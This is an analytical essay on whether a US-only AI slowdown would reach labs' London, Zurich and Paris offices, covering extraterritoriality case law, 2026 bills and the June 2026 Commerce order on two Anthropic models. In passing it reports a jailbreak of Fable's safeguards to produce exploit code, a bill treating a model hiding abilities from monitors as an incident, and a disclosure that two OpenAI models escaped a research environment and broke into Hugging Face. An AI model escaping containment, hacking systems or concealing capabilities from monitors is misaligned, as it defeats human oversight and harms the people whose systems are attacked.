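Meta built a language group in London from about 2018, after hiring the team of Bloomsbury AI, a British start-up. The group helped develop retrieval, a method in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Several of its leading members have since left for Google DeepMind and other companies, and it is not clear how many researchers remain. Meta also has a lab in Montreal, which opened in 2017. Its first head, Joelle Pineau, later ran FAIR and left Meta in 2025.

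Zurich may now be Meta's most relevant site in Europe. The company has worked on virtual reality there since 2016, which has little to do with language models, but the three researchers it hired from OpenAI joined its superintelligence effort. If they still work from Zurich, Meta has a small group there with experience at two other frontier firms. Inside IT also reports that Meta and other American companies have recently taken more office space in the city. Meta doesn't publish how many researchers it has in each city, so it isn't possible to tell how much of its space is for AI.

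### How much does a lease reveal?

The largest numbers in the table are planned figures. Anthropic's new London office could hold 800 people, roughly four times its London staff when it took the space, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups*. White said the office "gives us room to grow into." The company wouldn't pay for so much room if it didn't intend to hire, but it could hire more people there without doing any more frontier work.

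Office space costs far less than the people who use it. The Tages-Anzeiger estimated the rent on Anthropic's reported space in Zurich at about two million francs a year, or about 13,000 francs a desk. OpenAI's average British employee cost £2.3 million in 2025. These are different firms in different cities, and most of the £2.3 million was in shares, but a desk evidently costs less than one per cent of what a firm might spend on the person sitting at it. A fast-growing company therefore loses little by leasing more space than it needs, and reduces the risk of running out of room for new staff.

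AI companies leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, The Next Web reports. This competition for space also gave companies that expected to need offices in 2028 a good reason to sign leases early.

You can't tell from the size of an office what people will do in it. OpenAI's new London building has 88,500 square feet. Its new Dublin building has about 88,000, according to Stan, but OpenAI has announced no research there. If Anthropic filled all 800 places in London and kept the present mix of staff, it would have about 240 researchers there. But it could fill most of the new places with salespeople and have hardly more researchers than it does now.

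The people a lab hires abroad and the work they lead would be better evidence than the size of its offices. Examples would be job advertisements in London for specialists in large training runs, or a London researcher in charge of a major stage of developing Claude or GPT, particularly if that person reported to someone else in London.

In a slowdown, leased office space would remove one practical obstacle for a firm that wanted to bring researchers over from California, because they would have somewhere to work. Based on staff numbers from April 2026, the two new London offices would have room for about 940 more people in total. Local hires will fill some of those places before any slowdown begins.

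### Which offices could lead a frontier model?

To lead the development of a frontier model, an office would need people who could run each stage: preparing the data, designing the network, the main training run, later training and testing. It would also need someone with the authority to choose between competing ideas and decide how to use the chips. On the available evidence, no foreign office of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta has all of this at the end of 2026.

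Headcount alone doesn't rule out the overseas offices. Fourteen people in one laboratory produced the first Llama, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have more researchers than that in London. AI tools may also let a small team do more. Chen told City AM that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help, had reached a level where "we can rely on them." A US-only slowdown would presumably leave at least some existing models in use, and good coding agents can help a team of 30 researchers run more experiments.

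But training the first Llama was a much smaller job than training a leading model is now. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of chips, each more than four times the size of the whole Llama cluster. Firms have also added long later stages of training, in which models practise coding, doing research and using other software. Agents can help with much of this, but somebody still has to know which problems matter and recognise when a costly run is going wrong. Few people have that experience, and most of those at these firms probably work in the United States.

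OpenAI's London office is probably the closest to being able to lead the development of a model, because its work ranges from training data to finished products and the company has promised it more responsibility. It would still need specialists in the main training run and in computing systems. Anthropic has more researchers in London, but they concentrate on safety. Its Zurich team works directly on Claude but is very small. Together, the two Anthropic offices have about 80 researchers and might cover more of the development process than OpenAI's London office does. However, they would have to work across a border, and as far as is known, neither has led the development of a whole model. Meta's Paris lab has done so, but most of the people who did that work have left.

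All of these offices could supply a component, and at least three already do: OpenAI's in London and Anthropic's in London and Zurich. Meta's researchers in Paris, London and Zurich could probably contribute work on images and language. The value of these contributions in a US-only slowdown depends on whether anyone could still combine the components. Better training data from London, for example, improves a model only when someone trains on it. If the limit allowed some large training runs in the United States, they could use London's work immediately, but otherwise most of it would have to wait.

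The offices in Dublin, Tokyo and Munich, the Paris offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's applied lab in Singapore could do neither without new people. Their engineers know how to connect a finished model to a bank's computers or a manufacturer's records. A few could retrain, but a firm in a hurry would have little reason to start with them if it had experienced researchers in London and Zurich.

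These judgements could soon be out of date. Anthropic's Zurich team roughly doubled in six months, and OpenAI's departed founders show that a team can shrink even faster. An office as small as Zurich could become much more capable by hiring ten people who had run large training jobs elsewhere, and outsiders might not notice until they updated their LinkedIn profiles.

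## Would a US-only slowdown bind the offices abroad?

The answer depends mostly on what the limit applies to. A rule can cover a place, such as every data centre on US soil. It can cover a person or a company, and may then still apply when they work abroad. It can also cover any model above a certain size, whoever trains it, or a good such as an AI chip.

OpenAI's London staff could still do large training runs on chips in Norway if a ban applied only to runs inside the United States, but not if it covered US companies and everything they control. The outcome is harder to predict if Congress bans anyone from training a model above a certain size without saying where the ban applies. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that Congress meant anyone in the United States, and they would have a fair chance of winning.

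### What courts assume when Congress is silent

US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. This rule of interpretation, called the presumption against extraterritoriality, doesn't limit Congress's power to regulate Americans and American companies abroad.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued the bank under US securities law over an alleged fraud that began at a mortgage company it owned in Florida. The Supreme Court still ruled against them, because the provision they relied on concerned buying and selling shares, and they had bought theirs in Australia.

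*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) turned this reasoning into two steps. A court first asks whether Congress clearly indicated that a provision applies abroad. If not, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning what it is mainly about, and asks whether the relevant conduct happened in the United States. The European Community had accused the tobacco company of joining a money-laundering scheme with drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the racketeering statute's prohibitions reach some conduct abroad, because Congress built them on other offences that expressly apply there. But it also held that a private party can sue under the statute only over an injury in the United States. The provisions of a slowdown law could easily differ in reach in the same way.

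The Supreme Court held in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) that broad terms like "any" and "every" do not overcome the presumption that US laws apply only within the United States. In *Foley Bros. v. Filardo* (1949), it had already refused to apply a law on working hours to an American cook employed by an American contractor in Iraq and Iran, although the law covered "every contract" with the US government.

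The closest precedent for AI is a case that began in 2013, when federal prosecutors got a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were on a server in Dublin run by Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. Although Microsoft could have retrieved the emails from the United States, a federal appeals court decided in 2016 that the warrant didn't cover them, because the statute was about protecting the privacy of stored messages and these were stored in Ireland. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data they control whether it is "within or outside of the United States." A US technology company can therefore win the argument that a US law doesn't reach its operations abroad, but Congress can remove that defense with a short provision.

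If a court decided that a slowdown law was mainly about the computation, the law would cover London staff using chips in Iowa. A federal court in Connecticut reached a similar result in *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), when it allowed charges against a hacker who had broken into computers there from Russia. If the chips were in Norway, the computation would be foreign, and prosecutors would have to show that some other conduct central to the law, such as a decision in California, had taken place in the United States. No court seems to have ruled on where a training run happens when the researchers and the chips are in different countries.

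Even a law that applies to "US persons" abroad can fail to cover an overseas office. Under the Treasury's sanctions on Iran, the term covers US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. It includes a US company's foreign branches, which are part of the company, but not legally separate subsidiaries such as DeepMind Technologies Limited and OpenAI's British company. The term would still cover some of their researchers, because an American citizen in London is a US person. A limit on US persons alone could therefore let British and French staff continue a project that their American colleagues had to leave.

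### How Congress and agencies reach subsidiaries

Congress has extended a US law to American companies' overseas workplaces before. In March 1991 the Supreme Court held that the federal law against employment discrimination did not protect an American working for a US oil company in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the law that November, and it now covers US citizens who work abroad for US employers or for foreign companies those employers control, except where compliance would break the host country's law.

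Sanctions on Iran provide a stricter model. Foreign subsidiaries of US companies could once do business there if no US person took part. Congress ended this in 2012, and section 560.215 of the Treasury's regulations now prohibits a foreign entity that a US person owns or controls from knowingly making a deal with Iran that would be illegal for a US person. The rule applies if the US person holds at least half the shares or a majority of board seats, or otherwise controls the entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions. If the subsidiary breaks the rule, the Treasury can fine the American parent. It doesn't need a British court to enforce the penalty because the parent's money is in the United States.

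A neighbouring section of the Iran regulations bars US persons anywhere from approving, financing or facilitating a foreign person's deal if the US person couldn't lawfully make it. A similar rule on frontier work would matter a great deal even if it did not apply to the subsidiary directly, because the London office depends on US staff for funding approval and engineering help. In California, a finance officer could not approve payment for a training run in Norway, and an engineer could not help fix the run when it failed.

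The outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025, is less strict. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. Section 850.302 requires a US person to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a foreign entity it controls from making a deal that the rule would prohibit for a US person. Control generally means having more than half the voting power. To judge whether a parent has done enough, the Treasury considers factors such as the parent's agreements with the subsidiary, its use of shareholder rights, staff training and internal audits. Under this model, a parent that took all reasonable steps could comply even if its subsidiary disobeyed.

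That difference would matter less for AI laboratories than for many other businesses. A parent company might honestly fail to notice a small investment by a distant subsidiary, but OpenAI or Google could hardly claim to have tried and failed to stop a training run it was paying for, on chips it had provided. Either model would probably bind the overseas offices described here.

The outbound rule also combines a subsidiary rule with a compute threshold. Among other things, it prohibits investment in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). A drafter could change the rule to prohibit training runs instead of investments and keep most of the rest.

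Both models can change. The Obama administration let foreign subsidiaries resume much of their business with Iran in 2016, and the Trump administration withdrew that permission in 2018. In December 2025 Congress put the outbound programme into statute and told the Treasury to write new regulations within 450 days. Host governments can also object, as the European Union did when it forbade European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Iran.

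### Which of these approaches do the bills use?

Four proposals from 2026 come up in discussions of a slowdown. Only one would stop companies from training advanced models, and it is unclear whether it would apply to their overseas subsidiaries.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Section 3 would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains and the local effects of data centres. The halt would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts that have the power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. The bill doesn't specify a country, but a court would almost certainly read it as covering only US construction, particularly since it refers to federal permits, American electricity bills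 and union jobs.

Section 3 also lets existing data centres keep running. OpenAI could train a new model in Texas the day after the bill became law, and its London staff could help. The limit would constrain firms gradually, as they outgrew their existing machines. Meanwhile, they would have a reason to build new capacity abroad.

Section 4 of Sanders's bill would require the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those Sanders wants in the US. The ban would also cover shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

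To meet this test, Britain would need laws under which the government approved AI products before release and ensured that workers shared the economic gains. It would also need to deny data centres subsidies, require them to create union jobs and let communities reject them. It's hard to think of any country that has all these laws, and the United States doesn't. The test's immediate effect would be close to a worldwide embargo on new AI hardware from the United States.

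Section 4 would limit the hardware available to London researchers and their British competitors, but unlike a subsidiary rule, it would not restrict what the researchers train. It covers only hardware that is being moved, so chips already installed in Norway could stay there and keep running. The bill also does not restrict sending model weights abroad. The embargo would have little effect in its first months, then more as chips wore out and newer models needed more of them.

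The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders unveiled with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September, goes much further. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human abilities across most tasks or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on advanced systems, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as those trained on 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed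 by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Under *Kiobel*, such general words are not enough to make a law apply abroad. The law on nuclear weapons, whose penalties Sanders and Casar cite as a model for their own, is much clearer. It forbids any person "inside or outside of the United States" to take part in developing a nuclear weapon.

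Their summary also commits the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. A government lawyer could cite this as evidence that Congress cared about development abroad. A company's lawyer could reply that Congress planned to address it through diplomacy and trade rules, which would be unnecessary if the ban already applied everywhere. The company's reading seems slightly better, at least for the work of a foreign subsidiary with foreign staff and chips.

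The government would have a stronger argument against the parent company. If executives in California approved the run, paid for it and sent over the weights, a prosecutor could argue that the company was developing the model in the United States. The bill would also punish anyone who tried to "circumvent" the pause, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. US authorities might be able to dissolve a British subsidiary's owner, though not the subsidiary itself. Few executives would want to test the presumption against extraterritoriality with those penalties at stake, so the law might stop work in London even if a court would later have found that the law did not cover it.

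The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mainly about models in use. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as a model hiding its abilities from a monitoring system or killing at least ten people through unintended conduct. Violating such an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

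The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and, together with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Neither test depends on where the company or its chips are. The bill also allows investigations abroad, "consistent with applicable law." That provision wouldn't settle whether the rest of the bill applies abroad, because the Supreme Court held in *Morrison* that when Congress extends one provision abroad, the others don't automatically apply there too.

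In practice, Homeland Security would address its order to the parent company, which could turn off its model everywhere. The order would probably apply to an overseas office's work only if that work caused an incident. Such an incident is plausible. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a research environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the department could not use the bill to stop a training run in Norway simply because the model was too capable.

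The fourth proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection, and none of its section headings refers to a pause. It would define a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or "initiated the training of," a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, together with its affiliates, earns over $50 million a year.

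That definition would make it harder for a parent company to avoid the rules by acting through a subsidiary. A company in California that ordered a London team to train a model would have initiated the training, wherever the chips were. The draft's definition of an affiliate covers control "through an intermediary" and, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct. It would matter more if the same wording appeared in a law that stopped training.

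None of these proposals contains an equivalent of the Iran rule in the provisions described here. Adding one would take only a sentence or two, so its absence is little evidence of what a future law would look like. If Congress became worried enough to stop frontier work in the US, someone in the debate would surely bring up overseas laboratories such as Google's in London.

### Could any of them become law?

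All four proposals date from the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

None of these proposals seems to have come close to becoming law. The Senate sent S. 4214 to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and the unofficial bill tracker Congress Docket still showed no further action in June (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The superintelligence ban had no bill number yet when its sponsors presented it in late September. The Obernolte–Trahan text began as a draft for comment. Representative Ted Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the Kill Switch Act in late July. Lieu was still calling for Congress to pass it that year in an interview his office posted in August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

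Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the superintelligence ban faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even some AI safety advocates held back. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach."

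President Donald Trump is an even bigger obstacle. At the United Nations that week he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins." He could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. His administration does restrict particular models when it sees a security risk. In June 2026, it barred foreign staff from two Anthropic models. A general slowdown before he leaves office in January 2029 would require him to change his mind, or many Republicans to vote against him.

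A common objection to the superintelligence ban is that China would continue. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues in ITIF (2026) that the ban would give Beijing an advantage and do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. "Nothing" is too strong if the ban stopped the frontier companies, since their rivals would need time to catch up. But if those companies could continue in London, the US would lose research jobs and gain little of that time. Supporters of a US-only limit therefore have more reason than its critics to care about how it treats foreign subsidiaries.

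### What if the firms limited themselves?

A voluntary limit avoids most of these legal problems. When a company promises not to train a certain kind of model, people would naturally take that to mean anywhere. Its managers control the subsidiaries, so they can apply the promise in London without Congress. A company could leave itself a loophole by promising only to stop work "in the United States" or in the name of one legal entity, but outsiders would probably notice.

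The best-known proposal for an AI slowdown had no geographical limit. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed an open letter that called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause, which the labs did not adopt, was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors," so it would have covered a laboratory in London as well as one in San Francisco.

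OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 also applies to models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. A model would get the same score whether a company trained it in Texas or Norway, so moving the work would not help the company stay within a limit.

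The larger doubt is whether firms would accept a US-only limit. S. 4214 cites statements by several of their leaders as evidence of support for a slowdown, but these statements are conditional. Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A US-only slowdown would not meet either condition.

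A company's promise to slow down is easier to escape than a law, because the company can revise the promise or interpret it loosely, and outsiders know little about what its laboratories are training. Overseas offices add only slightly to this problem, because a company willing to break its promise could do so just as secretly in California.

### One training run in Norway

Suppose the British subsidiary of a US firm trains a model on 40,000 chips in Norway for 100 days. A Norwegian company owns the cluster and installed the chips before the slowdown began. The researchers work in London, and a few of them are American. The parent pays for everything.

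An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so the whole run would use about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, it would cost $240 million. The model would therefore exceed the size threshold in every proposal that has one, leaving only the question of whether the rule applies in Norway.

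A ban on training in the United States would not stop an overseas office from training a model on a cluster in Norway. The construction freeze in S. 4214 would not stop it either, since nobody is building on US soil. Under the bill's export section, the run could start on the existing chips, but the cluster's owner could not import replacements for AI use unless Norway had comparable laws. If the cluster had previously done other work, such as weather forecasting, the switch to AI might count as a transfer within the country, because US export law uses that term for a change in an item's use as well as a change of user.

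A rule for US persons would force the American researchers off the project. If it also barred them from helping others, the parent would have to stop sending money, advice and weights, and the project would probably fail. A rule modelled on the Iran sanctions would prohibit the run itself and let the Treasury fine the parent. A rule modelled on the outbound investment rules would require the parent to take all reasonable steps to stop the run, which here would mean not paying for it.

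The subsidiary would have a reasonable legal defence against the superintelligence ban's pause, but the parent would have a much weaker one. If the company went ahead with the run, it would need federal approval to release the model to American customers. The Kill Switch Act would let the run continue unless the model caused an incident. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would probably treat the parent as a frontier developer and subject it to audits.

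London staff who trained the same model on chips in the United States would have fewer ways to avoid the slowdown, because part of the work would take place there.

| Kind of rule | London staff using US chips | London staff using chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training in the United States | Almost certainly bound | Free |
| Freeze on building data centres (S. 4214, section 3) | Free to use existing US data centres | Free |
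| Ban on chip exports (S. 4214, section 4) | Unaffected | Free to use chips already there, but cut off from new ones |
| Limit on US persons only | US citizens and permanent residents bound; the subsidiary may be free | The same |
| Limit on US persons, with a ban on helping others | The firm could not lawfully provide the chips | Subsidiary free, but without its parent's money or help |
| Limit on US persons and the companies they control | Bound | Bound |
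| Ban on training by "any person" (the superintelligence bill's pause) | Very probably bound | Uncertain for the subsidiary; risky for the parent and its executives |
| Shutdown orders after an incident (Kill Switch Act) | Free until an incident | Free until an incident; an order to the parent would probably reach the model |
| Transparency and audits (Great American AI Act draft) | Free to train; the parent has to comply | Probably the same |
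| Company-wide promise | Covered | Covered |

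## What happened when Washington barred foreign staff from two Anthropic models?

In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the company's best models. It needed no new law to do this, and the ban lasted at least two weeks. This is the closest thing to a test of what Washington could do to offices in London and Zurich during a slowdown, although the officials were worried about hacking and were not trying to slow AI development.

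### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this account and adds that every other model the company tested could write the same code.

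The government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Commerce also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report on the letter.

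Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention Fable. For four days, Anthropic's foreign researchers could therefore lawfully use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable, the version made for the public. Because the two versions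 are the same model underneath, the exemption probably restored most of what the researchers had lost.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce." By the time access returned, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give the government more early access to important new models, warn it promptly of serious safeguard failures, and provide staff and compute for joint testing.

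### How one letter could do this

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, usually by publishing which items need a licence for which countries. BIS can act more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports.

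BIS has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This helps explain how Commerce could act three days after the models came out.

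Under US regulations, an export can take place inside the country. If a US company gives controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, that counts as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals.

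A British researcher in California could keep using Fable if she had a green card, but not if she was on a temporary visa. An American in London is a harder case because he isn't a foreign national, but giving him access might count as sending the model abroad. The regulations also treat a company incorporated outside the US as foreign, so a British subsidiary would need a licence whatever passports its staff held.

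Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered everyone who was not American or a permanent resident, so a Swiss researcher in Zurich needed a licence because of a risk involving Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The risk was plausible. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern, and Semafor reported that US officials thought some of the organisations with access to Mythos had links to China. But in *Commerce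 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this risk to justify a worldwide requirement.

Four members of the House, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 sets out for emerging technologies. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. His explanation was about is-informed letters in general. It may hold for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it doesn't obviously address the separate process in section 4817.

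### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers called the order novel partly because of what it controlled. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce seemed to be treating an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have covered only weights. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item in his letter.

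Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a way round this. Each of a model's answers might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop something the regulations already control. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) called the government's legal authority "plausible". Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted two named models and did not mention their answers. The answers also did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

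The larger dispute is over remote access. A customer in Toronto who uses Fable sends text over the internet and gets text back. The model's weights never leave US territory, as Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of use is not an export. A foreigner could use software on a US server as long as she couldn't download it and didn't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website when Lutnick's letter arrived.

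The government could reply that a language model is unlike other software because users can copy much of its ability without seeing the weights. They can do this through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this.

Harvard Law Review answers that the regulations already deal with a similar problem. Programmers write source code, which computers run as object code. With a lot of effort, an expert can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If that risk doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make model access one. This seems the better reading of the current rules. It is less convincing as policy, because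 distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a valuable product.

Most of this argument is about customers, though, and overseas researchers are in a different position. Harvard Law Review sets aside Anthropic employees who use the weights directly, and says access to weights is probably a release of technology. Someone in Zurich who develops Claude may need to load and alter the weights and read the training code, while a colleague in London who tests the finished model may need no more access than a customer has. A court could therefore have struck down the order for customers but upheld it for much of the Zurich team. It isn't certain that the order would have been upheld for researchers who work on weights they can't download from US servers. Still, the legal case for applying the order to staff who build models was probably stronger than criticism of the order suggests.

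### Has anyone settled the question?

Anthropic objected in public but did not sue. Its customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the models were informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from some restrictions.

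Legion dropped its lawsuit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on the case. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption."

The BIS rule of November 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers remote access to chips, not models. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing, but not entirely overturning, the position BIS took in its advisory opinions. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights. To restrict a particular model again, Commerce would probably have to write another letter or create a new classification.

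The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access to items that the export regulations cover. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 with 369 votes in favour, according to Timewell (2026), but the Senate doesn't seem to have voted on it. Mayer Brown takes the bill's existence as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to show that a model is an item the regulations cover.

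### What happened to the research?

Neither Anthropic nor the press seems to have published anything about the order's effect on research in London or Zurich. In its two statements, Anthropic confirmed that the order covered foreign employees, but it did not say how many were affected or mention any delayed projects. According to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, the New York Times found confusion and concern inside the company, and many workers still didn't know the reason for the order nearly a week later. These findings do not show how much work stopped.

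Most of Anthropic's researchers in London and Zurich were probably foreign nationals, who could still use Opus 4.8 and other older models under the order. Many experiments don't need the newest model, so much of their research could have continued. But for two weeks, the foreign staff would have had to leave it to others to test Mythos 5 for dangerous abilities.

Some Anthropic staff presumably kept working with the models, because during those weeks the company investigated Amazon's findings and trained the new filter for Fable. Unless Commerce quietly granted licences, anyone who used Fable for this had to be a US citizen or permanent resident. The June order would have pushed work from London to California, the opposite of the shift people worry about in a US-only slowdown.

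The order may have disrupted California more than Europe. Anthropic has only about 80 known researchers in London and Zurich, and it probably employs more foreign researchers than that in the United States. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, is right that a rule based on nationality would affect far more than the overseas offices. But he goes too far in arguing that if the government applied the same rule to every laboratory, developing frontier models might become illegal because so many foreigners work on them. A firm could give the work to citizens and permanent residents, and Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction within two weeks.

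Anthropic may find a second order easier to obey. HSF Kramer noticed that the company changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort users by nationality, it could cut off only foreigners. Another order would then disrupt its business less, and the government might be more willing to issue one.

### Could Washington do the same in a slowdown?

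The order took effect within hours. The Commerce Department did not need help from a British or Swiss court, because Anthropic controlled access to the models and its executives were within reach of US prosecutors. Anthropic said publicly that the government was wrong but complied the same evening. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, observes that Washington can withdraw a leading American model from every user outside the United States at a few hours' notice. Anthropic's employees in London had no more protection than its customers there.

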